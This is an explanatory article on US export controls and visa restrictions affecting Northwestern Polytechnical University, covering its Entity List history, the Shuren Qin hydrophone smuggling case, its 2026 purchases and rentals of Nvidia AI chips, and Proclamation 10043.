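# Northwestern Polytechnical University and US Export Controls

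## The university, the Entity List and the license requirement

Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU) is a public university in Xi'an, in northwestern China, that concentrates on aviation, space and marine engineering. It is one of the Seven Sons of National Defence, universities run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that do a great deal of defense research. NPU works on aircraft, missiles, drones and underwater vehicles. A Reuters report, *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), also lists satellites among its work and describes its ties to the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, as deep. US officials list institutes or innovation centers under NPU's name in Beijing, Chongqing, Ningbo, Qingdao, Shenzhen and the Yangtze River Delta.

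The United States has restricted sales to NPU since May 14, 2001, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, a public list of foreign organizations and people. Anyone who wants to send NPU something covered by US export rules must first get a license, and since August 2019 officials have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial.

### How the rules sort goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers US export controls on civilian goods, software and technology, including those that also have military uses. In 2001 it was called the Bureau of Export Administration. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most weapons fall under separate State Department rules. The EAR apply to items "subject to the EAR", which include nearly everything inside the United States, US-made goods wherever they are, and some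 foreign-made goods that contain US parts or depend on US technology.

BIS keeps a control list of the more sensitive items. Each class has a five-character code, such as 5A992. The first digit is the broad category (5 covers telecommunications and information security), the letter is the type of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology), and the last three digits identify the class. Codes ending in 999 are catch-all classes with light controls. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is EAR99. Most ordinary commercial goods are EAR99, and a US company can normally ship them to most countries without a license.

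The Entity List overrides the general license rules for particular customers. Each entry specifies which items need a license and what policy officials follow when they review an application, so two organizations on the list can face quite different restrictions. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides which organizations to list. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Control Policy*, the part of the EAR that contains the list, requires the committee to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee does not have to publish those facts, and in NPU's case it has published very little.

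### The entry in 2001, 2016 and 2019

NPU's entry has had three main versions.

| In force from | Items that need a license | How officials judge an application | Reason BIS published |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2001 | Items on the control list, except classes ending in 999. EAR99 items are free | Case by case; refusal if the export would make a material contribution to missile proliferation | No facts about NPU |
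| September 20, 2016 | All items subject to the EAR | As in 2001 | Some encryption products had become EAR99 |
| August 14, 2019 | All items subject to the EAR | Presumption of denial | None |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Entity List* (2001) first listed NPU, along with eleven other Chinese organizations, under three levels of license requirement. NPU and four research institutes received the least strict, which exempted EAR99 goods and the 999 classes. Two other organizations had an exemption only for EAR99 goods. Exports to the remaining five required a license for every item subject to the EAR.

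One of those five was Beihang University in Beijing, then called the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Like NPU, Beihang is one of the Seven Sons, and officials reviewed applications for both universities under the same missile standard. But from 2001 US suppliers needed a license to send Beihang even ordinary goods such as pencils, while for the next fifteen years they could send the same goods to NPU without one, a difference the bureau did not explain.

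The notice also did not explain why either university was on the list, or describe anything that any of the twelve had done. The only clue is the review policy. For eleven of them, including NPU, officials were to refuse a license if the export would contribute materially to the spread of missiles. The exception, a nuclear fuel plant in Baotou, was subject to a nuclear standard instead. Baptista says NPU was listed for alleged missile-proliferation activities and military research. The first reason fits the review policy, but the notice does not mention military research as such.

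The 2001 entry gave only the university's name. BIS amended it in December 2010 and September 2012. By 2016 the entry also included three variant spellings, such as "Northwest Polytechnic University", and five street addresses in Xi'an, probably added in those amendments. At least two of the addresses are on the same road, named once in Chinese and once in translation. Neither amendment can have extended the license requirement to EAR99 goods, since these were still exempt in 2016, according to the next notice.

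That notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2016), gives a reason unrelated to NPU's conduct. On the same day, BIS implemented changes agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. These changes took several classes of encryption products off the control list, making them EAR99 items. Twelve Chinese organizations, including NPU, had entries that exempted EAR99 goods, so they could have received the encryption products without a license. BIS prevented this by changing all twelve entries to cover every item subject to the EAR. The change was much broader than necessary, since BIS could have kept the exemption for EAR99 goods other than encryption products. Instead, the license requirement also covered goods such as glassware and office chairs.

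In August 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2019) added a reference to section 744.11 of the EAR to the university's entry and changed the license review policy to a presumption of denial. Section 744.11 is the general provision for organizations that act against US national security or foreign policy interests, so the entry was no longer based only on missile concerns. BIS gave no reason for either change, although it gave reasons for new listings in the same notice. For instance, it added four Chinese nuclear companies over efforts to acquire advanced US nuclear technology for diversion to military uses.

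Two details in the notice suggest that the decision was specific to NPU. BIS revised several other entries from 2001 at the same time, including those of missile institutes, but left them under the old case-by-case missile standard. Modifying an entry also requires a unanimous committee vote, so every department on the committee must have agreed to the stricter policy, though their reasons are not public.

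### The entry today

As of July 13, 2026, the core of NPU's entry in the Code of Federal Regulations was the same as in 2019. It required a license for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. The policy is more lenient for Sichuan University, which gets case-by-case review, and stricter for Suma Technology, a computer company, which faces a "policy of denial".

The entry has also grown to ten aliases and thirteen addresses. Three of the aliases are the old variant spellings, and the other seven are the university's branches, such as its Shenzhen Research Institute and its Chongqing Innovation Center. Because the entry names these branches, a seller doesn't have to work out whether one of them, hundreds of miles from Xi'an, is legally part of NPU. BIS has also corrected the university's street name and postal code, which were misprinted in the 2016 and 2019 versions. NPU's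 entry cites a rule in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected typographical errors in 27 entries, 11 of them Chinese.

It is less clear whether the listing also covers additional foreign-made goods. Some entries carry a numbered footnote that extends the EAR to more goods made outside the United States when the listed organization is involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) widened the controls in this way for 28 Chinese organizations already on the list. NPU was very likely one of them, because its entry cites the same page of that rule as the entry for Sugon, a supercomputer maker, which does have the footnote. But as of July 2026, NPU's entry had neither the footnote nor the accompanying reference to the section on foreign-made goods.

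A foreign-made item therefore needs a license for NPU only if it is subject to the EAR for another reason, such as its US content. However, advanced AI chips need a US license for China under separate rules, which covered the Nvidia processors that NPU bought in 2026.

### What a seller must check

A company with a possible sale to NPU has four questions to answer.

1. Is the item subject to the EAR? If it is not, the Entity List has no bearing on it. Technology that arises from research meant for open publication is generally outside the rules, which matters a good deal for academic work.
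2. Is NPU a party to the deal? It counts as one if it is the buyer, an intermediary that handles the goods on their way, the final recipient or the end user.
3. Does a license exception apply? License exceptions are standing permissions that let exporters ship certain goods without an individual license. For a listed organization they are unavailable unless its entry allows them, and NPU's entry allows none.
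4. How will officials judge the application? They start from a presumption of denial, and they also apply any other review policy that fits the item or its intended use.

A sale to a trading company in Xi'an needs a license if the goods are going on to an NPU laboratory, just as a direct sale would. The 2001 notice covered exports from the United States and reexports from one foreign country to another. The present rules also cover transfers within a country, so a Chinese distributor needs a US license to sell NPU US-made instruments that are already in Shanghai. It is less clear how the United States would enforce this against a firm with no US presence. BIS can also notify a seller that it needs a license to deal with an unlisted company if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the company is a front for a listed one.

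The effect of the three versions is easiest to see with an ordinary item. Suppose an NPU chemistry laboratory orders a magnetic stirrer, a small motorized plate for mixing solutions, from a US manufacturer, and the stirrer is EAR99.

In June 2001 NPU was on the Entity List, but its entry did not cover EAR99 goods such as the stirrer. The manufacturer could therefore ship the stirrer without a license unless another rule required one. The main such rule applied if the manufacturer knew that the stirrer was for missile work.

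In October 2016 the same order needed a license. A stirrer already on its way aboard a ship or plane when the rule took effect on September 20 could continue without one. Officials reviewing an application still had to ask whether the export would make a material contribution to missile proliferation. They would consider its end use, how much the item mattered for building missiles, and any assurances against misuse. A stirrer for a university laboratory seems unlikely to make such a contribution, so the manufacturer had a fair chance of approval, though it would have to apply and wait.

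From August 14, 2019, the manufacturer still needed a license but was much less likely to get one. Refusal became the default, and the manufacturer had to show why this sale deserved an exception. It still helps that the stirrer is useless for missiles, but that is no longer enough to secure a license. Exporters can always apply, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) points out, and BIS estimates that the form takes about half an hour to fill in. The likely refusal would deter a seller more than the paperwork would.

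The 2016 change had the largest effect on which goods need a license. A seller's chances of getting one changed most in 2019. Only the 2019 change mattered for sensitive equipment on the control list, which had needed a license since 2001.

### Getting off the list

Any listed organization can ask BIS to remove or modify its entry by writing to the chair of the interagency committee with its reasons. BIS may remove an organization that no longer engages in the conduct that led to its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or one that no longer poses a significant risk. The committee reviews the request, and a BIS official sends the agency's final decision in writing. BIS estimates that a request takes about 15 hours to prepare.

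Such requests sometimes succeed. In the same 2019 notice that tightened the policy on NPU, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed three companies that had requested removal. Two were related Chinese companies, Jereh International and Yantai Jereh Oilfield Services, which had been listed for a little over three years. The third was a trading company in the United Arab Emirates, which had been listed for about a year and a half.

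NPU would find removal from the list much harder. A majority of the committee can add an organization, but removal takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep NPU on the list. The university would also have to answer a case that has not been made public, since neither the 2001 notice nor the 2019 notice contains an allegation it could rebut. If the objection is to its military research, NPU could meet it only by giving up a large part of what it does. It is not known whether the university has ever applied for removal. The law restricts BIS from disclosing what is in a removal request, so an unsuccessful one could leave no public record.

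### Companies that the university owns

Chinese universities commonly own companies that commercialize their research, and for most of the Entity List's history, the list did not cover those companies unless BIS named them. BIS's Affiliates Rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025, extends the restrictions on a listed organization to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organizations. The law firm Linklaters' *Commerce Department Enhances Entity List Restrictions* describes the rule as a marked departure from longstanding practice.

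The rule counts indirect holdings and adds up the shares of different owners. If NPU held 30 percent of a drone company and another listed university held 25 percent, the total of 55 percent would bring the company under the Entity List. If the owners' entries differ, the strictest terms apply. A seller that cannot determine who owns its customer must resolve the question or get a license before it ships, unless a license exception is available. A company covered because of its owners can ask BIS to change its owner's entry to exclude it.

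The rule applied for only six weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on November 10, 2025. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) then prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027, without giving a reason. The suspension is easy to miss because, in July 2026, the online edition of the Code still printed the 50 percent test without noting that BIS had suspended it.

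For now, a company that NPU owns is not subject to the university's listing if the entry does not name it and NPU has no part in the deal, though other export rules may still apply. If BIS lets the suspension run out in January, any company in which NPU holds at least half the shares will face the same license requirement and presumption of denial as the university. Nothing will change for the seven branches, since the entry already names them.

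## How restricted goods were sold to the university

NPU has obtained US technology despite the Entity List in at least two documented cases. In 2015 and 2016, a marine instruments dealer bought underwater microphones for NPU from a Mississippi manufacturer, which believed they were going to a different university. According to procurement records, in 2026 NPU bought Nvidia AI chips and rented access to others under its own name, from Chinese suppliers.

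### The hydrophone orders

Shuren Qin, a marine biologist, founded LinkOcean Technologies in the Chinese port of Qingdao in 2005. The company imported marine instruments from the United States, Canada and Europe and resold them to customers in China, including research institutes and the navy. Qin became a permanent US resident in 2014 through an investor visa program, settled in Massachusetts and continued to run LinkOcean.

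*Affidavit of Special Agent Jon Bentsen* (2018) reconstructs the NPU orders from emails on Qin's laptop. Bentsen, a Homeland Security investigator, swore it to support criminal charges, so its details are allegations. Qin later admitted the central one, that he had hidden the real buyer's identity from the manufacturer.

In the summer of 2015, according to Bentsen, someone at NPU asked LinkOcean for prices on hydrophones, devices that detect sound underwater. The manufacturer quoted $69,000 for 40 of them with cables. On August 20 a LinkOcean employee told the manufacturer that the end user was a Professor Yang at NPU. The manufacturer replied the same day that NPU was on the Entity List and that the sale would need a license. Qin asked which documents the license application required.

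About two days later, the NPU contact called LinkOcean's office and told the staff not to mention the university in overseas orders. The contact explained that NPU "is partly a military unit", so orders naming it would run into difficulty, and suggested naming Shaanxi Normal University instead. By August 30 the plan had changed, and Qin told the manufacturer that the hydrophones were for a Dr. Chen at Xi'an Shiyou University. He blamed the earlier order on a new salesperson and asked the manufacturer to delete it.

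To check Qin's claim, the manufacturer asked how and where the customer would use the hydrophones and how it would keep them safe, and requested a letter of assurance on the customer's letterhead. Qin forwarded these requests to a second contact at NPU, whom he addressed as a professor. This contact had already filled in a false end-user certificate and offered to find someone to stamp it with Xi'an Shiyou's seal. The letter came back on Xi'an Shiyou letterhead, with a promise not to pass the goods to anyone on a US restricted list. Before the letter arrived, the manufacturer had already concluded that it no longer needed a license, because the end user had changed.

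In December 2015 the manufacturer shipped the 40 hydrophones to Xian Overland, not knowing that NPU wholly owned the company. The manufacturer sent LinkOcean 18 more in March 2016 and another 20 that December. Under the Affiliates Rule, which is now suspended, NPU's restrictions would also cover Xian Overland, and checking who owned the company might have stopped the first shipment.

### Why the hydrophones needed a license

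The hydrophones were in class 6A991, a class of sensors that exporters can generally send to China without a license. These sales needed one only because NPU was on the Entity List.

The December 2015 and March 2016 shipments fell under the 2001 version of NPU's entry, which exempted only EAR99 items and classes ending in 999. The December 2016 shipment fell under the version that took effect that September, which covered everything subject to the EAR. The change made no difference for these goods because they were not exempt under the 2001 version.

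Neither Qin nor LinkOcean ever applied for a license. An honest application might have seemed worth trying, because officials were still using the case-by-case missile standard and 40 hydrophones have no obvious use in a missile. But Bentsen stated that the United States had never granted a license to export any US goods to NPU. If that is right, the policy before 2019 was much harsher in practice than on paper, though Bentsen did not say how many applications had been made.

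Bentsen is less reliable on the history of the listing. The affidavit attributes the 2016 tightening to increased security risks from NPU, but BIS gave a different reason at the time.

The Entity List worked at first, because the manufacturer recognized NPU's name within a day. But the manufacturer could not establish who the new customer was, because all its evidence came from Qin and, through him, from NPU. The false name also meant that the government did not have to review the order, since Xi'an Shiyou needed no license for goods of this class. The manufacturer had grounds for suspicion, because the same dealer wanted the same 40 hydrophones for another university in the same city, ten days after hearing that NPU needed a license. It might have learned whether Xi'an Shiyou was really the customer by calling the university on a number that Qin had not supplied.

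### How investigators found the exports

US authorities discovered the NPU shipments while investigating a different attempted purchase. In April 2017 Riptide Autonomous Solutions, a US maker of underwater vehicles, reported that Qin had tried to buy one for Chinese customers. *United States v. Shuren Qin* (Casper, 2020), a ruling by the trial judge, describes the undercover operation that followed. Qin discussed buying underwater vehicles with the agents and asked for prices on sonobuoys, floating devices for detecting submarines that US companies cannot export to China. He asked one agent not to tell a manufacturer that the customer was in China. He said this was because he had found a better price through a third party and did not want the manufacturer to know.

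Riptide and two other manufacturers refused to sell underwater vehicles to Qin. These companies, some of which supplied the US Navy, made more obviously military products than a hydrophone maker and were evidently harder to persuade.

In November 2017 border officers questioned Qin at Boston's Logan Airport and took his laptop and phone. According to the later appeal ruling, *United States v. Shuren Qin* (Barron, 2023), the research institutes that investigators knew to be LinkOcean customers were not on the Entity List at the time. Export filings were little help because about 31 of them named LinkOcean, a reseller, as the final recipient, even though it often or always knew who would use the goods. Agents found the hydrophone emails near the end of a 60-day search of the devices, roughly two years after the first shipment.

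### What prosecutors alleged and what Qin admitted

In June 2018 a federal indictment in Boston charged Qin, LinkOcean and NPU with conspiring to export goods illegally, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported in *US Charges Chinese University Over The Illegal Acquisition Of American Submarine Warfare*. By April 2021 the university had still not appeared in court, according to Raymond, who covered the case for Reuters. It is unclear what has happened to the charge since. A US court has no practical way to make a Chinese state university attend, and NPU already faced an obvious penalty, the loss of access to US goods.

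Bentsen had counted 78 hydrophones, worth more than $100,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Allegedly Exported Devices with Military Applications to China* (2018) announced further charges against Qin that October, but put the number at "at least 60" without explaining the change. The shipments of December 2015 and December 2016 add up to exactly 60, so prosecutors may have left out the one in between. They also accused Qin of exporting robotic boats and other unmanned vessels, and of supplying $8 million in goods to bodies controlled by the Chinese government between 2015 and 2018.

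Qin pleaded guilty in April 2021 to ten counts, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Illegal Exports to Northwestern Polytechnical University* lists:

- one count of conspiring to export goods to NPU without licenses
- two counts of smuggling hydrophones
- four counts of money laundering, for moving more than $100,000 from Chinese to US bank accounts to further the scheme
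- one count of visa fraud, for certifying in 2016 that he had committed no crime as a US resident
- two counts of lying to federal agents

Qin admitted to illegally exporting only the 60 hydrophones, worth about $100,000. The plea did not cover the $8 million allegation. One of the lies was his statement at the airport that he exported only instruments that attach to buoys. By admitting that this was false, he in effect conceded that he had exported other equipment, but not that doing so was a crime. The other lie was that he had no customers on the Entity List, when he had at least two, NPU and the National University of Defense Technology.

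Prosecutors asked for 90 months in prison, near the bottom of the federal sentencing guidelines range of 87 to 108 months. In September 2021 Judge Casper sentenced Qin to 24 months and a $20,000 fine. Qin also faced deportation proceedings after prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Illegal Exports to Northwestern Polytechnical University*.

The defense argued that Qin did not know what NPU wanted the hydrophones for and that civilian scientists also use them. Sara Silva, a lawyer for Qin, denied that the technology was top secret, the Taipei Times reported. The hydrophones' export classification supports Silva's denial, since an ordinary Chinese university could have bought the same model without a license. But the manufacturer had told Qin in writing that a sale to NPU needed one. Prosecutors stressed that hydrophones can be used in anti-submarine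 warfare and that NPU develops underwater drones. They did not say in their announcements of the plea and the sentence what NPU did with these hydrophones.

Qin's plea allowed him to appeal only whether agents could lawfully search the laptop and phone without a warrant. This mattered because the charges rested on the emails. In January 2023 the appeals court upheld the convictions. Chief Judge Barron reasoned that the agents needed only reasonable suspicion for a search at the border, and that Qin's earlier dealings and misleading answer at the airport gave them enough. The court acknowledged that a 60-day search "certainly pushes the bounds" of the border exception, but accepted it because the devices held more than 800 gigabytes of data, mostly in Mandarin, and some of the files were encrypted.

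A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also penalized Qin with an order, *In the Matter of Shuren Qin* (2023), that bars him from taking part in any export of items subject to the EAR until September 8, 2031.

### AI chips from Chinese suppliers

NPU got AI chips under its own name. In Chinese procurement records from 2026, Baptista found the university named as the customer in one purchase of Nvidia processors and five contracts for rented computing.

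| Deal | Part of NPU | Chips | Price | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, October | Management school | 2 H200s | 874,700 yuan (about $123,000) | Not reported |
| Two seven-month rentals, awarded in January | Cybersecurity school | 8 H200s in each | 441,700 and 441,000 yuan | Fine-tuning AI models and reinforcement learning |
| Rental of older chips, apparently two contracts | Not reported | 8 A100s and 8 A800s | Not reported | Not reported |
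| Rental, April | Another institute | At least 24 A100s | 375,000 yuan | Structural and fluid-dynamics simulations |

Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology sold the university the two H200s, which are among Nvidia's most capable chips for training and running AI systems. Reuters could not find contact details for the company. Several other little-known Chinese firms provided the rentals.

None of the stated uses is explicitly military. Fine-tuning adapts an existing AI model to a task through extra training, and reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. Engineers simulate structures and the flow of air or water to design bridges and airliners as well as missiles and submarines.

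Renting was far cheaper for short projects. NPU paid about 437,000 yuan for each H200 it bought. For about the same amount, the cybersecurity school rented eight H200s for seven months under the 441,700-yuan contract, or about 7,900 yuan a month per chip. At that rate, the rent on one chip would take about four and a half years to reach the purchase price. The advantage of renting was larger than these prices show, because the rent included the server, which a chip bought on its own still needs. But a buyer keeps the chip and does not have to run its work on someone else's machine.

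The records are evidence that NPU awarded these contracts, but they do not confirm that the suppliers delivered. Chinese law requires public bodies to verify that a supplier can fulfill an order before announcing the winner, so delivery is likely. The records contain little about where the chips came from or where the rented servers were. NPU, Nvidia and BIS did not respond to Reuters' questions.

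### The January 2026 rule on H200 sales

In January 2026 the Trump administration began to allow some H200 exports to China, case by case, but NPU remained subject to the Entity List restrictions, including the presumption of denial. The January rules also require safeguards to keep blacklisted organizations and military users from using the exported chips remotely, so a Chinese computing company that imports H200s under the policy is not supposed to rent them to NPU.

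The policy may still have helped NPU indirectly, by putting more H200s on the Chinese market for resellers to buy. That could explain the October purchase. It does not explain the cybersecurity school's rentals well, because NPU awarded those contracts the month the policy began. The H200 came out after the United States had restricted chips of its class, so China should have had few, if any, lawfully imported H200s before the policy. Unless the rented servers were in another country, they probably contained smuggled chips. The A100s and A800s could be older stock, because Nvidia sold both models in China before US rules barred them.

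The last company able to stop the hydrophone sale was an American one that knew the rules and wanted to follow them, but for the chips it was a Chinese reseller, which probably had little reason to fear BIS. NPU posted the record of its H200 purchase on its website. Baptista reports that Beihang, another listed university, bought four A800s the same way in April for 489,000 yuan. Baptista's review of 26 procurement and corporate records also found restricted Nvidia chips at several other Chinese institutions. To stop such sales, US controls have to work before the chips reach a Chinese reseller.

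### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Renting out computing power is harder to control than selling chips because export rules mostly concern the movement of goods, and a customer who uses a server over a network never receives the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this in a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's term for AI, says the rule targets remote computing through data centers in third countries. For example, a Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips might rent them in Malaysia.

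The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the test. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, needs a license if they know that two things are true:

- The chips will go into a data center that serves companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
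- The computing power available to those companies will exceed 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations.

An H200 rates at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. All the chips that NPU is known to have rented in 2026 come to about 4 percent of that. A small foreign data center could rent NPU the same capacity without exceeding the threshold, unless its other Chinese customers brought the total above it, since the rule appears to count their capacity together. The rule also combines data centers that are linked to work as one. It is unclear whether a public university counts as a "company" for this purpose, but that may not matter much for NPU, because it rents from Chinese companies.

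In principle, the rule can apply to servers inside China, because it applies worldwide and covers transfers within a country, including when the owner of the chips starts using them for a restricted purpose after the original sale. But it adds little there, because exports of these chips to China already needed a license, and a supplier with a few dozen of them would fall far below the threshold.

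BIS would also struggle to enforce the rule against a Chinese supplier. Data centers that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19 to get a license or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for an operator in Singapore that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, but much less so for a reseller in Shaanxi that gets its chips through other channels.

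## US visas for the university's graduates

The Entity List restricts what NPU can buy, while immigration law governs whether its graduates can study in the United States. *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies. The order took effect on June 1, 2020. It does not name any universities, but it almost certainly covers NPU.

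The State Department and the Department of Homeland Security apply the proclamation under the Immigration and Nationality Act, which lets a president suspend the entry of any class of foreigners. The Entity List has no formal role, so consulates could still refuse NPU's graduates if BIS took the university off the list.

### Whom the proclamation covers

The order applies to Chinese nationals who want to study or do research in the United States on an F (student) or J (exchange visitor) visa. It covers master's students, doctoral students and visiting researchers, but exempts people coming for undergraduate study.

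Applicants have the required tie if they work, study or do research at a covered institution or on its behalf, or if they ever did so in the past. Someone who left NPU twenty years ago therefore still has it. Funding from a covered institution also counts, but only if the applicant still receives it.

The order covers any institution that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy. Trump defined the strategy as actions by or for the Chinese state to "acquire and divert foreign technologies" and use them to advance its military capabilities. Other US documents define it differently. *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, 2021) points out that the Defense Department's definition does not mention foreign technology. Under Trump's wording, a university that does defense research would be covered only if it also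 had some part in obtaining technology from abroad. The hydrophone purchases are the kind of conduct the definition describes.

Besides undergraduates, the proclamation exempts:

- permanent US residents, and the spouses of citizens and permanent residents
- members of the US armed forces, with their spouses and children
- people whom the United States must admit under international agreements, such as some travelers to the United Nations
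- people in fields that would not contribute to military-civil fusion
- people whose entry would serve law enforcement or the national interest

It also does not apply to other visa types. A US university appears to be free to hire an NPU graduate on an H-1B visa, the main one for skilled workers.

### How a consulate decides

A Chinese citizen with an NPU degree in aeronautical engineering needs an F visa to take up a place in a US doctoral program. The proclamation covers study above the undergraduate level, and the degree ties the applicant to NPU, so the decision depends on whether the State Department treats NPU as a covered institution and aeronautics as a covered field. The proclamation leaves the identification of covered people to the "sole discretion" of the Secretary of State or a designee, so the consular officer probably does not have to work out from scratch what NPU does. Aeronautics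 is probably a covered field, since Zwetsloot and colleagues' best guess is that the order covers all of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The officer will refuse the visa unless an exception applies, such as marriage to an American or a national-interest exemption.

*A Trump-era policy that shut out top Chinese students*, a CNN report carried by KTVZ, describes a visa refusal in which the interviewing officer stopped asking questions, typed for a minute or two and handed the applicant a paper stamped "PP10043".

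An officer has more room for judgment in less obvious cases, such as an NPU graduate who wants to study business, or a researcher whose only tie to NPU is a joint project with one of its laboratories. Consulates seem to have used this discretion unevenly. *Students hit out at US visa refusals* (Zhu, 2021) cites a May 2021 letter in which a Cornell University vice-provost raised the consulates' differing interpretations.

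The applicant has almost no way to challenge a refusal. US courts generally decline to review consular officers' decisions on people outside the country, a doctrine called consular nonreviewability. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) describes two exceptions, one for when a statute authorizes review and one for when the refusal burdens a US citizen's constitutional rights. A US professor who wanted the graduate in a laboratory might try the second exception. But the government would only have to show a "facially legitimate and bona fide reason", and a presidential proclamation would probably be enough.

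Applicants can generally apply again, but they cannot change where they studied. Their position is somewhat better while the case is still open. An officer who needs more information formally refuses the application while checks continue, and most courts that have considered the question allow applicants to sue over an unreasonable delay.

Students who leave the United States may need a new visa to return, and it can be refused even if they were granted one before. The PIE News, an education trade publication, reports on a doctoral student who had been in the United States since 2018, working on AI in transportation. The student visited family in China in the fifth year of the program, and a consulate refused the return visa under the proclamation. The student had to continue the program remotely.

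The proclamation does not apply to an applicant going to a US bachelor's program, even one who has already spent a year at NPU and wants to transfer. The officer still applies the ordinary tests, including whether the student plans to leave at the end of the stay. The exemption depends on the program, so the year at NPU counts if the same student later applies for a visa to do a US master's degree.

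Zhu's article includes an account of a visa revoked over a high school affiliated with NPU. If that account is right, officials have sometimes read the order very broadly, since a student who goes straight from a Chinese high school to a US college would normally have no tie to NPU.

### The evidence that NPU is covered

The immigration law firm Law and Border says the State Department has not announced which institutions the proclamation covers, but names NPU as a likely one. Zwetsloot and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) expected the government to keep its criteria secret so that China could not get around them.

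The evidence therefore comes mostly from applicants. A refusal slip obtained by China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, gives the reason as "attendance at Harbin Institute of Technology", another of the Seven Sons. In a 2021 report on about 500 refused students, the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah lists NPU and several others of the seven among the universities concerned. Boston University's *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US*, a notice to its students, says refusals seem to depend on where the applicant did an undergraduate degree.

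None of this is official confirmation, and the applicants' accounts reached the public partly through Chinese state media, which had an interest in publicizing them. But it would be strange for the State Department to refuse Harbin's graduates and accept NPU's. NPU is under the same ministry, has been on the Entity List for much longer and faces a US indictment for obtaining restricted goods.

### How many people it affects

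The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first four months of the policy. It also publishes an annual table of visa refusals by legal ground, *Immigrant and Nonimmigrant Visa Ineligibilities*. The fiscal 2020 table had a separate row for the proclamation. The US-funded broadcaster VOA reports 1,964 refusals under the proclamation in fiscal 2021. By fiscal 2022, the table had only a general row for all proclamations that suspend entry.

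| Fiscal year (to September 30) | Refusals | Refusals overcome | What the figures cover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 107 | 3 | Proclamation 10043, in force from June | State Department |
| 2021 | 1,964 | Not reported | Proclamation 10043 | VOA |
| 2022 | 1,764 | 123 | All such proclamations | State Department |
| 2023 | 1,209 | 75 | All such proclamations | State Department |
| 2024 | 1,102 | 48 | All such proclamations | State Department |

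The 2020 figure is low partly because consulates suspended routine services during the pandemic. The figures from 2022 onward are probably upper limits on refusals under Proclamation 10043, since they also include people of any nationality refused a temporary visa under other orders. VOA puts the 2021 refusals at about 2 percent of the visas issued to Chinese students that year. The share among graduate students must have been higher, because the visas issued included those for undergraduates.

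These statistics leave out people who never applied because they expected a refusal. Zwetsloot and colleagues tried to include them. They assumed that the order covered eleven universities, the Seven Sons and four others on the Entity List, and used the universities' employment reports to see what the class of 2019 did next. About 2,850 graduates had gone straight to further study in the United States. After allowing for people the reports miss, such as those who had worked for a few years first or had Chinese government scholarships, they estimated that the order blocked 3,000 to 5,000 students a year, or 16 to 27 percent of the Chinese students who start US graduate programs in science and engineering.

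The researchers had low confidence in this range, with good reason. They assumed that 150 to 2,150 people were missing from their count. This assumption brings the total into line with figures that unnamed officials had given the press, so the agreement between the two is weak confirmation. The researchers also treated 2,850 as a minimum, although it includes graduates who went on to study business or other fields that may be exempt.

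Only 343 of NPU's 6,334 graduates in 2019 continued their studies abroad. The university did not report how many of them went to the United States, so Zwetsloot and colleagues estimated the number at about 110, using the 32 percent average share at the other universities.

### Arguments over the policy

Trump argued that the Chinese authorities use some students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, to collect intellectual property, and that those with military ties are at high risk of being exploited or co-opted. On this view, an applicant's present intentions matter little because the Chinese state could make demands later. Many graduates of the Seven Sons go on to work for state defense companies or the military. A visa officer can easily check an applicant's degree but cannot establish their future loyalties in a short interview. The State Department had also told the Senate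 in 2018 that it lacked adequate legal power to refuse Chinese students it considered a risk.

The public evidence that such students steal technology is too weak to support the argument. In 2020, US prosecutors charged five Chinese scientists with lying on their visa applications about possible military connections. Daily Sabah reports that prosecutors dropped the charges in July 2021, after the Justice Department said an FBI report indicated that such offenses often had no connection to technology theft. One of the best-known convictions in this area was of Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who lied about ties to a Chinese university and a recruitment program. Lieber is American, so the proclamation would not have stopped him.

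Critics object above all that officials judge people by their alma mater. According to The PIE News, the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, complained in a report that officials do not assess the risk each person poses. NPU is an elite university, and it is unknown how many of its students consider defense work when they enroll. Some universities outside the Seven Sons and the Entity List also have laboratories that do military research, and the policy may miss their graduates.

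In the policy's defense, its exemptions for harmless fields and for the national interest leave room for individual judgment. Few applicants seem to benefit from them after a refusal, since only 3 refusals were overcome in 2020, compared with 107 new ones. But the statistics do not count the people whom officers exempted at the outset.

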